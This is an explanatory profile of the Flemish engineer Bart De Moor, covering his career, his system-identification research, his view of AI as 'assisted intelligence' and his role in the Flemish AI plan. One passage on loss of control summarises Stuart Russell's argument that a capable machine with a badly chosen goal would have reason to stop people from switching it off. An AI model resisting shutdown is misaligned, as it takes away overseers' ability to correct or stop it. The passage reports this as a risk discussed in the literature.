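# Bart De Moor on artificial intelligence and data policy in Flanders

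## Who is Bart De Moor, and how does his research bear on AI?

Bart De Moor, born in Halle in 1960, is a professor of electrical engineering at KU Leuven, a university in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. He works on mathematical models built from measured data, for factories, power grids and hospitals. He has also had a career in government, running or advising ministers' offices for much of the 1990s and again in the 2000s. He helped design the AI plan that the Flemish government launched in 2019, and has chaired the plan's training academy and a public company for data sharing. His views on AI carry weight in Flanders because he knows the mathematics and Flemish governments have taken his advice on science since 1994.

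Belgium is a federal state whose regions hold most of the powers over innovation policy. Flanders therefore has its own AI plan and its own innovation agency, VLAIO, which runs the part of the plan that puts AI to use in companies, according to the Flemish department for economy, science and innovation (EWI, 2024). The head of the industry federation Agoria complained in Solutions Magazine's *The lack of an AI strategy* that Belgium as a whole still had no AI plan a year into the current legislative term.

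### Between the university and the ministers

De Moor earned his engineering degree in Leuven in 1983 and his doctorate in 1988. He then spent two years at Stanford, with Thomas Kailath in electrical engineering and Gene Golub in computer science. Golub had helped devise the standard way to compute the singular value decomposition, a matrix calculation that much of De Moor's later work depends on.

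De Moor then moved into politics, and in 1991 he became head of cabinet to Wivina Demeester, the federal minister for science policy. A Belgian minister's cabinet is a personal staff that prepares much of the policy. From 1994 to 1999 he worked for Luc Van den Brande, the minister-president (head of government) of Flanders. Public funding for science and innovation almost doubled in those five years. In *Vlaanderen heeft een enorm groot buitenland*, an interview with the university's magazine Campuskrant, De Moor counted this among the team's great achievements and recalled having an extra two billion Belgian francs (about 50 million euros) to spend each year. The same team founded VIB, the Flemish biotechnology institute, and Technopolis, a science centre for children.

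In 1999 a scandal over dioxin in the food chain brought down the governing coalition, and De Moor went back to the university full time to start a line of research in bioinformatics. Yves Leterme, a later minister-president, recruited him in 2005 to head the cabinet for socio-economic policy. He then became the university's vice-rector for international policy. He told Campuskrant that he had never wanted a career in politics or big business, and that the university was his real habitat.

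Some of the dates differ between his own pages. For the Leterme years, KU Leuven's *Policy Work of Bart De Moor* gives 2006 to 2008, the CV by De Moor (2024) gives 2007 to 2009, and Academia Europaea's *Bart De Moor*, a biography at the academy that elected him in 2022, gives 2005 to 2007. Leterme led the Flemish government only from 2004 to mid-2007, so the last version fits best, perhaps with some months under a successor. Slides at KU Leuven (2004) add a period as chief of staff to Prime Minister Wilfried Martens from 1992 to 1994, but Martens left that office in March 1992, so at least the years must be wrong. The vice-rectorship began in 2009 and ended in 2012, 2013 or 2014, depending on the source, and the CV itself gives both 2013 and 2014.

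His current posts are less certain because his last full CV dates from January 2024. KU Leuven's page *Bart De Moor* still listed him as a full professor in late 2025. In mid-2026, the *Members* page of Leuven.AI, the university's AI institute, listed him as co-director and "Policy Liaison". KVAB, the Flemish academy of sciences, reported that he received two international distinctions in Sweden in 2026. For most of the other posts described here, the last firm date is January 2024, and he may no longer hold some of them.

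### His stake in the policies he discusses

Several of these posts give De Moor a stake in the questions he comments on. He is an architect and coordinator of the Flemish AI programme. Since 2020 he has also chaired VAIA, the Flemish AI Academy, which organises continuing education in AI. According to his list of lectures, KU Leuven's *Voordrachten*, he appeared before the Flemish Parliament as VAIA's chairman in June 2023, at a hearing on how rapid changes in AI make lifelong learning indispensable. He may well be right about lifelong learning, but he was also speaking for an organisation that depends on demand for it.

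De Moor became chairman of Athumi, the Flemish government's data utility company, in December 2022 according to KU Leuven's *Telex (short news)*, or in 2023 according to his CV. He co-signed the foreword to Athumi's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024). He also joined the governance board of the Belgian Health Data Agency, which deals with the reuse of health data for purposes beyond a patient's own care.

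De Moor also chairs the Capricorn Digital Growth Fund, a venture capital fund, and joined the board of the European Innovation Council in 2023. The page on his policy work gives both 2018 and 2020 as the year he became chair of the fund. His research has led to ten companies, five in health and five in industry. According to his CV, other firms bought four of them, namely Data4s (fraud detection), TrendMiner (data mining for the process industry), Cartagenia (genomics) and UgenTec (automated analysis of PCR tests). The managers of IPCOS, which makes process control systems, bought out their company. Silicos, which applied AI to drug discovery, and Lindacare, which monitored patients remotely, have stopped operating. The remaining three work on traffic models, imaging software and the monitoring of industrial data. The CV doesn't list De Moor's shareholdings, so the size of any personal financial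 interest is unknown.

De Moor is open about his part in the Flemish programme. *AI in Vlaanderen*, the long essay he wrote with De Vos and colleagues and the source for much of this account of his views, states at the start that all five of them work in parts of the programme. The KVAB academy volume *AI als aanjager van verandering* places his piece on how Flanders is doing in AI under the reactions of policymakers, which seems the right place for it. He is about as well informed as anyone could be on how the plan works, but he has a stake in whether it deserves its money.

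The wider public knows De Moor mainly as a lecturer. He lists well over a hundred talks since 2009, many of them for pensioners' universities, patients' organisations and business clubs. The list has far fewer television items: two on the business channel Kanaal Z, listed under 2019 and 2020, and a clip from the VRT and VTM news in 2014. His CV also includes regular guest appearances in science programmes on national radio and television since 2002, without naming any. In *Belg in lijst 'hottest' computerwetenschappers*, an article for the trade publication Data News, Kindermans (2014) reported that De Moor was the only Belgian among 117 computer scientists on a Thomson Reuters list based on citations. De Moor replied that he never writes his articles alone.

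### Finding a model in the measurements

De Moor's own field is system identification, which means building a mathematical model of a changing system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. Take a furnace. The gas supply is the input and the temperature is the output. Between them sits something that nobody measures directly, the heat stored in the walls. Engineers call such hidden quantities the state of the system: whatever the past has left behind that still matters for the future. In its simplest linear form the model consists of two equations:

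x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k)

Here u is the input, y the output and x the state, each at time step k. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, and B describes how the input changes it. C and D describe how the state and the input affect the output. The engineer has long lists of u and y and wants to find the four matrices, without even knowing how many numbers x should contain.

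One way to find the matrices is to guess their values and the size of x, measure the model's prediction error, and adjust the guesses until the error stops falling. In 1994, De Moor and his doctoral student Peter Van Overschee published another method, N4SID. It is a type of subspace identification and needs no starting guess.

It begins by arranging the measurements in a Hankel matrix, a table in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one time step. In the simplest case, where no input acts on the system, the entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, is C Aⁱ Aʲ x(0). The table is therefore the product of a tall matrix, which stacks C, CA, CA² and so on, and a wide matrix whose columns are the successive states. This means that however large the table is, it cannot have more independent rows than the system has state variables.

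The next step counts those independent rows using the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple layers, each with a weight called its singular value. The number of weights above zero is the number of states, provided the table is large enough and every state affects the measurements.

The tall matrix then gives the model. Its top block is C, and each block below is the previous one multiplied by A, so least squares (which minimizes the sum of squared errors) yields A. If the system has inputs, N4SID first uses a projection to remove the part of the future outputs due to future inputs. It then recovers the states from what remains and solves for A, B, C and D together.

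For example, a system without input produces the outputs 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The Hankel matrix is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 0.25]]. Its second row is half the first, and its singular values are 1.25 and 0, so the model needs only one state. The matrix is the product of the column (1, 0.5) and the row (1, 0.5). C is the first entry of the column, 1, and A is the factor that takes the first entry to the second, 0.5. Each output is half the one before, so the model predicts 0.125 next.

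Real measurements contain noise. If the third reading comes out as 0.27, the singular values become about 1.254 and 0.016. An exact fit now needs two states, but the second would only reproduce the measurement error. The engineer has to judge that 0.016 is small enough to ignore, and with one state the method then estimates A at about 0.508. In a large problem the singular values often fall off gradually, with no clear gap, which makes that judgement difficult.

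A second drawback of dropping the small singular values is that it gives the nearest simpler matrix, which isn't quite the same as the model nearest to the data. According to the publication list in Academia Europaea's *Bart De Moor*, subspace identification has become a standard way to initialise identification software. The drawback helps to explain this use, in which the method supplies a good first model that an iterative search can then improve.

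### Back to the Roots

De Moor's largest recent project, "Back to the Roots", challenges the field's reliance on that iterative search. It ran on an Advanced Grant of the European Research Council from January 2021 to December 2025. An iterative algorithm adjusts a model until no small change reduces its error, but a quite different model may still have a lower error. The project's report to the European Commission, CORDIS's *Back to the roots of data-driven dynamical system identification*, acknowledges that such methods work well in practice, but raises the questions of where the algorithm ended up and whether the resulting model is the best one, unique and reproducible.

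The noisy example can show the alternative. Take the readings 1, 0.5 and 0.27, and look for the series b, ba, ba² that comes closest to them in the least-squares sense. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero and eliminating b leaves a single equation:

a⁴ + 3.46a³ + 0.92a − 1 = 0

The equation has two real solutions, about 0.511 and −3.555. The first gives the best fit and the second the worst. The solutions are also the eigenvalues of a matrix made from the equation's coefficients (the factors by which the matrix stretches certain directions). Standard software computes all of them at once, so the method needs no starting guess and can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than those nearby. The best value, 0.511, differs slightly from the 0.508 of the subspace method. The difference hardly matters with three readings, but with many states and a long series, an iterative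 search can end up at a much worse model than the best one.

Larger problems lead to several polynomial equations in several unknowns, which De Moor's group turns into a multiparameter eigenvalue problem. The group multiplies the equations by ever higher powers of the unknowns, collects the coefficients in a large structured table called the Macaulay matrix, and extracts the solutions with the same kind of reasoning that N4SID applies to a Hankel matrix. The project's publications on CORDIS include an exact solution for systems without inputs, by Sibren Lagauw, Lukas Vanpoucke and De Moor, published in Automatica in 2026. The method takes a lot of computation, and by mid-2025 the group had moved to high-performance computers to handle more data points. At that point it still had to work out the general extension to systems with inputs.

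That leaves a wide gap between the theory and the data his group works with. For example, the group forecasts the load on the Belgian electricity grid using readings from 3,000 transformers every 15 minutes over five years, which is roughly 175,000 readings per transformer and more than 500 million in all. The group also combined neural networks with system identification in a 2022 paper on electricity demand. De Moor therefore has experience with machine learning, although his work is far from the large language models that now dominate the public debate.

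His lectures and project pages hint at how this training colours his view of AI, though this is a matter of interpretation. The introduction for lay readers to his KU Leuven project, *Back to the roots*, mentions neural networks and linear dynamical systems together, as two classes of model from which to pick the best by optimisation. To someone who thinks this way, a neural network is a flexible formula fitted to data, and the obvious question is how well it fits. Control engineering adds the habit of thinking in feedback loops. His group has worked on a system to regulate the blood glucose of intensive-care patients, where each dose changes the next measurement, and in 2014 he gave an industry audience a talk titled "Control: the hidden technology". He also likes models he can write down and check, and in 2019 he lectured in Zürich and Lund on why data science needs more mathematics.

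All this would incline him to see AI as a tool inside a process that people design and correct. This background may be less useful for understanding systems whose abilities surprise even their makers, because a linear model is defined by four matrices and rarely behaves unexpectedly.

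## What does he think AI is, and what does he hope and fear from it?

De Moor regards today's AI as a new and sometimes surprising kind of automation, and thinks the word "intelligence" raises expectations too high. He expects AI to change all of society gradually, and he wants people to keep making the decisions. The fullest statement of this view is *AI in Vlaanderen*, which he wrote with Maarten De Vos and Celine Vens of KU Leuven and Ann Nowé and Rob Heyman of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB).

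The essay gives no date or place of publication. De Moor and colleagues cite a newspaper article of 23 July 2022 but never mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of that year, so they probably wrote most of it in the second half of 2022. De Moor's research group probably registered it as a report in 2023, since its file number is 23-30. The essay describes AI as it was just before chatbots became widely used.

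### Automation rather than intelligence

De Moor and colleagues admit at the outset that nobody has a comprehensive scientific theory of intelligence. Instead, they take an ingredient of AI from each of several examples. Termites build metre-high towers with a kind of air conditioning because evolution, over thousands of generations, kept the variants that worked. Programmers imitate this trial and error in evolutionary algorithms. Ducks fly in a V because each saves energy in the slipstream of the one ahead, and many learning algorithms also search for the lowest value of some quantity. This comparison is rather loose, because a learning algorithm usually minimises a measure of its own errors, which engineers call "energy" only by analogy. A dog learns to fetch a stick through reward and punishment, which inspired reinforcement learning.

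Much of the argument rests on James Watt's centrifugal governor, which kept steam engines at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang from a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. When it slows down, they sink and the valve opens again. Nobody would call the device intelligent, although it seems to "know" when to act. The same goes for the float in a toilet cistern and for power steering. All of them use feedback, which means they compare a measurement with a desired value and correct the difference. Autopilots and chemical plants work on this principle too. De Moor and his co-authors likewise regard language models, and programs that repaint a family photo in the style of Van Gogh, as automation, though of a sort that can pleasantly surprise us.

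That last step is doubtful, because the designer of a governor knows in advance what it will do and why. Luc Steels, an AI researcher at the VUB who contributed to the same KVAB volume as De Moor, points out that billions of numerical parameters determine what a system like ChatGPT does, and that they have no clear meaning to people. So a governor's lack of intelligence is little evidence that a language model lacks it too.

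De Moor and colleagues see AlphaFold in the same way. The DeepMind program predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which determine what the proteins do in the body and which drugs can attach to them. It has produced about 200 million structures, covering nearly every known organism. De Moor and colleagues grant that people could never have done this by hand, but they attribute the breakthrough to far-reaching algorithmic automation, and they add scale to their list of ingredients.

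They also write that a newborn foal is many times more intelligent than the most advanced Tesla. They don't explain the remark, but presumably they mean that a foal can stand and walk within hours, without large amounts of training data. They say more about how brains differ from computers. Brain cells are slow and exchange analogue electrochemical signals, while chips carry out billions of digital steps per second. A brain adapts to errors, gets by with an inaccurate picture of the world and has learned how to learn. They claim that developers, by contrast, still have to program AI systems from the top down, which was already misleading in 2022. Developers write the training procedure, but the training sets the parameters, which is why Steels finds the result so opaque.

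The authors conclude that these systems are not intelligent, but without a theory of intelligence they have no measure to support that conclusion. They note that people built bridges long before Newton, and that the Wright brothers flew before anyone had worked out the basic laws of aerodynamics. By the same reasoning, engineers could build an intelligent machine without a theory of intelligence, and perhaps without recognising that it was intelligent.

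Steels calls it an overreaction to deny that a machine is intelligent once people know how it works. Playing chess, solving differential equations, checking a complicated proof and scheduling a country's trains all seemed to require intelligence until programs could do them. He points out that living things are no less alive because we understand their biochemistry. He was describing a general habit, not De Moor, and he is no enthusiast himself. He thinks ChatGPT predicts the next word without access to meaning, and that only a system's inner workings can show whether it deserves to be called intelligent. He and De Moor would probably have agreed about ChatGPT in 2023, but Steels is more open to calling a machine intelligent.

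### Three centuries of system technologies

De Moor calls AI a "system technology", one that, like electricity or computing, spreads throughout society and stays. The term comes from a 2021 report by the WRR, the Dutch government's scientific council. According to KU Leuven, he commented on the report at an expert meeting in Brussels in February 2022.

De Moor and colleagues tell the history of such technologies as a chain. Newton's mathematics made it possible to describe moving systems. Attempts to understand steam engines then produced thermodynamics. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism underlies modern power and communication networks, and quantum theory led to the transistor and so to the computer. Biology followed, from the structure of DNA to the human genome. AI draws on all of this, and in the KVAB volume De Moor adds that it also needs enormous amounts of energy, which people too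 often take for granted.

The authors hope this history will temper what they regard as sky-high expectations. The field's past, in which periods of optimism alternated with "AI winters", gives them some support. In 1956 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, often seen as the start of AI, thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in a single summer. The expert systems of the 1990s could explain their reasoning, but engineers had to interview specialists at length to fill them with rules.

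The history is good evidence that AI will spread and stay, but weaker evidence that it will do so slowly. De Moor and colleagues also write that system technologies increasingly speed each other up. If that is right, AI should change society faster than its predecessors did. The WRR's own researchers drew a less reassuring lesson from the same concept. In *Mission AI*, the English edition of their report, Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers (2023) expect changes that are "fundamental and unpredictable". Members of the Vlaams Parlement, the Flemish Parliament, warn in a concept note that current policy can't cope with the speed of the AI revolution and that Flanders isn't ready for AI agents and autonomous systems. De Moor doesn't deny that the impact will be drastic, so the disagreement is mostly about pace.

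### "Assisted intelligence"

De Moor and colleagues call the name "artificial intelligence" an almost desperate form of wishful thinking. They have little patience either with the definition by the European Union's high-level expert group, under which AI systems show intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting, with some autonomy, to reach specific goals. They find this so general that it means almost nothing. (A thermostat would arguably qualify.)

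They would prefer the A in AI to stand for "assisted". Assisted intelligence helps people make decisions and takes over tedious, repetitive work. One of their examples is an exoskeleton that helps a disabled person move. They also suggest "automated" and "augmented", the latter for systems that combine very different sources of data so that a decision is based on more evidence.

The idea appeared in De Moor's lectures before the phrase did. His slides for an October 2020 keynote at VIVES, a Flemish university college, are titled *Artificial Intelligence Fact or Fiction?* and describe one application after another as a "decision support system". The applications range from traffic on the Antwerp ring road to telephone and credit card fraud. In one project, software forecasts how well a transplanted kidney will work, to help doctors judge whether the patient needs a biopsy. A diagram of the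 future of AI shows human experts giving feedback to the models and people making the decisions.

But some of his own work goes beyond support. His group designed a controller for the Demer, a river that caused more than 16 million euros of damage when it flooded in 1998. This type of controller uses a model to predict water levels and calculates the gate settings itself. "Assisted intelligence" therefore covers both software that advises and software that acts, and the difference between them is what matters to anyone worried about human control.

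In *How is Flanders doing in AI?*, the slides for a November 2023 talk, De Moor described AI as intelligence shown by a machine, which mimics human cognitive functions through massive computing power and a "tsunami of data". He put question marks after emotion and self-consciousness. He thought ChatGPT could help with writing and learning, but listed bias, ethics, privacy, language and domain knowledge as problems. In the KVAB volume, which appeared soon afterwards, he still preferred a version of his own term, "assisting intelligence". KU Leuven's *10 Most Recent Talks* lists a lecture of 5 March 2025 titled "AI als nieuwe systeemtechnologie" (AI as a new system technology). He was therefore still using that framework, though we can't tell from the title whether newer models had changed what he meant by it.

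"Assisted intelligence" has a clear advantage as a rule for using AI, because it keeps a person responsible for the decision. It works less well as a description of the technology. In that sense the new name is wishful thinking too, though more modest, because whether a model "assists" depends on the people who deploy it. The same model can advise a doctor in the morning and run unattended at night.

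### Where he expects AI to help

Health care comes up most often. De Moor and colleagues hope for progress in intensive care, in the diagnosis and treatment of cancer, and in monitoring patients at home with wearable sensors. De Moor also describes a "digital twin" for heart patients, a set of predictions that doctors could update whenever new measurements arrive.

Outside medicine, the authors want AI to help manage the water, gas and electricity networks, run the ports and railways, track fine dust and nitrogen, and prevent dangerous situations in crowds. In science, they hope it will search telescope data for signs of dark matter and the results of physics experiments for evidence of a unified theory. In January 2024, according to KU Leuven, De Moor also lectured on how AI can help decipher and identify Franco-Flemish polyphony, the many-voiced music of the 15th and 16th centuries.

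Results on the electricity grid fell far short of such hopes. In the first round of the Flemish AI programme, researchers tried to work out which cable, and which of its phases, each house is connected to. Their methods started from a single type of data, such as grid maps or voltage readings from digital meters. De Moor, one of the programme's coordinators, admits that energy experts consistently did better. This supports his caution better than the foal does. The plan for the next round was to imitate how the experts reason, by combining several kinds of data and estimating the uncertainty.

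### The three deficits

De Moor describes the risks mainly as ways society lags behind a new technology. A democratic deficit arises when citizens and members of parliament don't understand the technology well enough to weigh its benefits against its threats. In the KVAB volume he says this regularly leads to overregulation. A legal deficit arises when parliaments legislate too slowly, sometimes only after something has gone wrong, so that whatever the law doesn't forbid seems to be allowed. The ethical deficit concerns what people should do with a technology once they know how to build it.

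De Moor sees all three deficits in every system technology, not just in AI. They make an awkward set, since one leads to too much law and another to too little. He could reply that better-informed politicians would avoid both mistakes, which is plausible. But the scheme is then hard to prove wrong, because someone who criticises an AI law, or the lack of one, can always blame one of the deficits.

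De Moor and colleagues imagine cameras that use facial recognition to identify traffic offenders automatically. A government could then go beyond a fine and deduct "social credits", after which the offender might be unable to take out a loan. The software may work exactly as its makers intended. The harm comes from the penalties the authorities attach to it, so better engineering wouldn't remove it. De Moor and colleagues also mention early publications on letting AI carry out certain forms of justice.

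De Moor's worry about bias is more technical. The obstacles to fair AI that he lists include a lack of reliable data on what the right decision would have been, the lack of a universal definition of fairness, and developers' limited control over the rest of the decision process. He also asked his audience whether AI systems can learn to make ethical choices and deal with differing opinions, and he left both questions open in his slides. His other concerns include lost jobs and military uses of AI.

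### Loss of control

De Moor and colleagues say little about people losing control of AI. They note that growing automation, and the autonomy it brings, raises many ethical questions. They consider the questions about pure automation old, because Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), raised them more than sixty years ago.

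De Moor and his co-authors are probably referring to Wiener's 1960 article on the moral and technical consequences of automation. Wiener warned there that a machine may act too fast for people to step in, so people had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. The warning's age doesn't mean that anyone has dealt with it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell built on it in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a capable machine with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore accept correction. De Moor and his co-authors recommend the book as reading on the current state of AI but don't discuss this argument, so the recommendation doesn't show what De Moor thinks of it, or of the risk that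 AI could cause human extinction.

Yves Moreau, a colleague of De Moor's at KU Leuven, discusses control at much greater length in the KVAB volume. He defines agency as the ability to set goals, sense one's surroundings, and plan and carry out a reasonable course of action. By this definition, even a thermostat arguably has a little agency. De Moor and his co-authors use a very similar device, the governor, to show that a machine can regulate itself without being intelligent. Moreau argues that machines can take over decisions whether or not they are intelligent.

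He finds examples in daily life. Software screens job applicants before any person reads their letters. An algorithm suggests a better birthday present than the buyer would have thought of, and the buyer agrees, so it is no longer clear who chose it. Moreau suspects that talk of a *Terminator*-style catastrophe distracts from more credible worries. Still, he expects human and digital decisions to become impossible to separate, and he asks whether such a society would need people in the long run. This is a serious problem for "assisted intelligence", because someone who approves every suggestion is formally in charge but may decide very little in practice.

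### Mere automation, and wishes that can't come true

De Moor set out these views between 2020 and 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. His claims that AI is automation rather than intelligence and that some of its users' wishes will never come true are especially vulnerable to such progress.

De Moor and colleagues described the autonomy of AI as very relative and based mostly on pre-programmed automation. Their own example, AlphaFold, fits that description badly, because developers can't program in a protein shape that nobody knows. The comparison with a foal is safer, since predicting protein shapes is unrelated to standing up.

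Whether AlphaFold's work counts as intelligence or automation is largely a dispute about words. De Moor and his co-authors call it far-reaching automation, but a computer automates whatever it does, so on that usage nothing a later system achieved could count as intelligence either. Anyone who would call a human biologist intelligent for working out the same structures has to say what the machine lacks. One candidate is consciousness, which De Moor and his co-authors discuss, including Roger Penrose's hypothesis that it arises from quantum effects in the brain. They concede that nobody can yet explain consciousness, and it isn't obviously the same as the ability to solve hard problems.

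De Moor's other contestable claim, made in the KVAB volume, is that users often expect miracle solutions, many of which will never be possible. He gives no example, so no single result can refute him. He is certainly right about wishes that contradict themselves, and the lack of a universal definition of fairness leads to an example.

Suppose that software looks for fraud in two groups of 100 people. Group A contains 50 fraudsters and group B contains 20. In each group, the software catches 80% of the fraudsters, and 80% of the people it flags are guilty. In group A it flags 50 people, 10 of them honest. In group B it flags 20 people, 4 of them honest. An honest person therefore has a 20% chance of a false accusation in group A (10 out of 50) and a 5% chance in group B (4 out of 80). A client may also want those chances to be equal. More intelligent software can make fewer errors, but it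 can't meet all three requirements unless it makes no false accusations.

It is risky to predict that AI will never do something that is merely difficult. According to Steels, people once thought that even chess was beyond machines. Optimistic forecasts can fail too. Steels recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but in 2023 there was a shortage of radiologists. De Moor had good reason to tell companies and hospitals that the AI of 2023 couldn't do everything they hoped for, but much less reason to say what AI would never do.

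## What did he help build in Flanders, and how does he judge it?

De Moor helped design the Flemish AI plan and, unsurprisingly, considers it well designed but short of money. Outside evaluators also rated the research highly, but they found much less evidence that the plan had led companies to use AI.

Philippe Muyters, then the Flemish innovation minister, launched the plan in 2019 at a cost of 32 million euros a year. According to The Brussels Times' *Flanders launches action plan on artificial intelligence*, Muyters conceded that Flanders had neither the scale nor the public budgets of the United States or China. Of the 32 million, 12 million goes to research, 15 million to companies that develop or introduce AI, and 5 million to ethics, training and outreach. The last share supports VAIA, a knowledge centre that advises on the legal and social side of AI, and amai!, a programme that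 involves citizens in AI research.

### From grand challenges to "situated AI"

The research part, FAIR, brings together the universities of Leuven, Ghent, Antwerp, Brussels and Hasselt and four research centres: imec for nanotechnology, VIB for biotechnology, VITO for energy and the environment, and Flanders Make for manufacturing. In the KVAB volume, De Moor counts more than 40 research groups. The money is for "strategic basic research", here meaning levels 2 to 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly from a worked-out idea to a laboratory test.

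FAIR 1.0 ran from 2019 to 2023 and combined "grand challenges" for researchers with use cases, which were applications with outside partners. OECD's *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025) lists four grand challenges, beginning with help in making complex decisions. FAIR 2.0, which runs until 2028, has two. The larger, AI Driven Data Science, continues the work on complex decisions. The other, Situated AI, concerns systems that act partly on their own in a changing environment and work in real time with people and with each other. Such systems do not fit the term "assisted intelligence" well, at least if it means that people make the decisions.

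One of FAIR's use cases is AI for the smart electricity grid in Flanders. For example, a grid operator may want to know how each house is connected. A street cable usually carries three phases, and many houses draw on only one. If most of the car chargers in a street share a phase, that phase can overload while the others have spare capacity.

Voltage readings offer a way to find a house's phase. When one house starts charging a car, the voltage drops slightly for its neighbours on the same phase, so houses whose voltages rise and fall together probably share one. But other changes on the grid can hide the drop. AI that needs little data because it also draws on experts' knowledge and experience would suit a problem like this. VUB's *Flanders Artificial Intelligence Research Program* lists such AI as one of five themes for the second round.

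### The paradox of demand articulation

While designing FAIR 1.0, De Moor and his colleagues talked to potential users of AI. All of them saw an urgent need for more AI in their own surroundings, but they often couldn't say exactly which problem it should solve. De Moor calls this the paradox of demand articulation. He blames a language barrier, because "AI" covers many different problems and solutions, and users lack the technical vocabulary to pick one.

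Suppose a hospital asks for AI in its emergency department. Before a researcher can do much with that request, somebody has to decide whether the software should predict how many patients will arrive tonight or which of them will need a bed. Somebody also has to check that the hospital has recorded the data the software could learn from.

It isn't much of a paradox, since patients also want to get better before they know what is wrong with them. Vocabulary may not be the main obstacle either. *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues, 2023), the consultancy Technopolis's evaluation of the plan for the Flemish government, concluded that most Flemish companies weren't yet digitally mature enough for AI. Some of the subsidy schemes attracted too few applications. Learning the jargon won't help a firm much if it still keeps its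 orders on paper, and some of the people who told De Moor that they urgently needed AI may have been following fashion.

De Moor describes several remedies. VAIA organises hundreds of activities a year, and he describes the paradox as central to its work. The academy offers continuing education and has a doctoral school, according to UHasselt's *Flemish AI Academy 2024 (Research)*. Companies can also attend workshops and master classes or get limited individual coaching, according to Departement EWI's *The three parts more in detail*. Those with a concrete problem can turn to Blikopener, a project in which ten university colleges share their applied research, according to VLAIO's *Advies en begeleiding*.

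The other remedy is to show people examples. FAIR has launched more than 30 use cases for others to follow, in health, planet and energy, industry, and society. They cover areas such as intensive care, personalised dermatology, machine maintenance and public employment schemes.

It is hard to tell whether any of this works. Van der Graaf and colleagues report that VLAIO's activities reached a few thousand companies, but a company can attend a workshop without changing anything afterwards. They couldn't establish how many organisations had taken up the use cases, and they didn't assess whether VAIA had improved professionals' knowledge of AI because that was outside the evaluation's scope.

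Chatbots now avoid part of the problem, because people can tell them in ordinary words what they want and try again if the answer disappoints. *AI-Barometer* (Standaert, Lecocq and colleagues, 2026), the Flemish government's survey of AI in business, found that 47.6% of Flemish companies used generative AI by 2025. Only 10.6% used machine learning, according to figures from the same survey that De Roo, Van Rompuy and colleagues (2026) presented to the Flemish Parliament in *Conceptnota voor nieuwe regelgeving*. Predicting when a particular pump will fail still takes a precise question and the right data, so De Moor's paradox probably still applies to that kind of AI.

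### Research from the bottom up

De Moor's views on science policy predate the AI plan and are less tied to it. He and his colleagues think governments sometimes pursue quick results and forget how many innovations began with curiosity. They want steady public investment in fundamental research alongside applied work and company research. AI still has many open fundamental questions, such as why an algorithm arrives at a particular solution and what the mathematical foundations of learning are.

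Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council who led the KVAB's inquiry into AI, reached a similar conclusion. The academy recommended that individual researchers choose the research topics, partly because the field had often abandoned promising lines of research too early. FAIR only partly follows this recommendation, because it funds strategic research with some application in view.

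De Moor and colleagues also argue that, to build a research institute, the government should wait until a strong group of researchers exists and then support it generously. Imec grew around the engineer Roger Van Overstraeten, and VIB around leading biotechnologists from several universities. The government agrees on the management structure with the researchers instead of imposing one. Every five years it sets performance criteria, and the results weigh heavily in the decision to extend the funding.

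With this approach, ministers don't have to guess which field will flourish. But the evidence for it is a short list of successes. De Moor and colleagues mention no institute that grew from below and failed, and no field that Flanders missed because no group there was strong enough to ask for money. VIB also had help from above, from the minister-president's office, where De Moor worked at the time.

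The AI plan fell short of this model. De Moor and colleagues write that it meets many of their criteria or will do so in future, but van der Graaf and colleagues found that it lacked concrete targets. FAIR had set a target in advance for only one indicator, the number of organisations taking part in publicly funded projects, which was to rise by at least 50% between 2019 and 2023. It easily passed that target. The plan's overall aim was to "give an impulse" to digitalisation and the use of AI, which almost any activity would achieve.

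FAIR also had to apply for its money each year. The evaluators recommended five years of funding instead, with part of the money for the last two years dependent on a review in the third. Their recommendation is closer to De Moor's own model than the plan he helped design was.

De Moor and colleagues place Flanders among Europe's leaders in total research and development spending, at more than 3% of its economic output. De Roo and colleagues confirm this, reporting 3.52% for 2023, second in the EU to Sweden's 3.60%. Public spending was only 0.81% of output, below the 1% target, so Flanders ranks high mostly because of private spending.

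De Moor and colleagues would also like a Flemish council to think about the future. It would follow developments in science and technology, estimate their effects on society, and draw lessons from the past. The WRR, whose report on AI they admire, is an obvious model. But they don't say who would sit on the council or whether ministers would have to respond to its advice. Without such rules, a government could easily ignore it.

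### A flat budget

De Moor's main complaint is that the Flemish government didn't raise the AI programme's budget in 2024. He had expected an increase because the programme's international advisory board and an independent committee of experts had, in his words, reviewed FAIR 1.0 extremely positively. He adds that AI research budgets had risen considerably in every region and country bordering Flanders.

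Van der Graaf and colleagues give him a good deal of support. They interviewed researchers, convened a panel of international experts and analysed publications up to the end of 2021. They judged the research to be of high quality and often among the best in the world. The researchers won seven grants from the European Research Council and attracted more outside money than they received in subsidy, though little of it came from companies. The experts thought the consortium's request for a larger budget was reasonable and suggested adding 10%, partly to hire seven software engineers who would turn research code into usable tools.

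"Extremely positive" is still too strong. The evaluators also found fewer journal articles than in other countries, little international collaboration and a weak link between research and companies. They advised against leaving the next interim review to the advisory board, one of the two bodies De Moor cites, because they wanted reviewers with more distance from the field. They suggested considering a higher budget for research only. The case for spending more on company subsidies is much weaker, given the poor response to some of them.

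A flat budget also buys less each year. Salaries took 73% of FAIR's subsidy, and Belgian wages rise automatically with prices. On a budget of 12 million euros, a 10% rise in wages costs almost 0.9 million. The government added some money for this during the first round, but if it stops, a flat budget will pay for fewer researchers.

De Moor gives no figures for the neighbours. FARI, a joint AI institute of the two Brussels universities, is one example that fits his claim. It received 10 million euros for 2021 to 2024, according to Innoviris (2025), the Brussels region's research funder, but the money came from the European recovery plan. One institute can't show what happened to budgets in the Netherlands, France or Wallonia.

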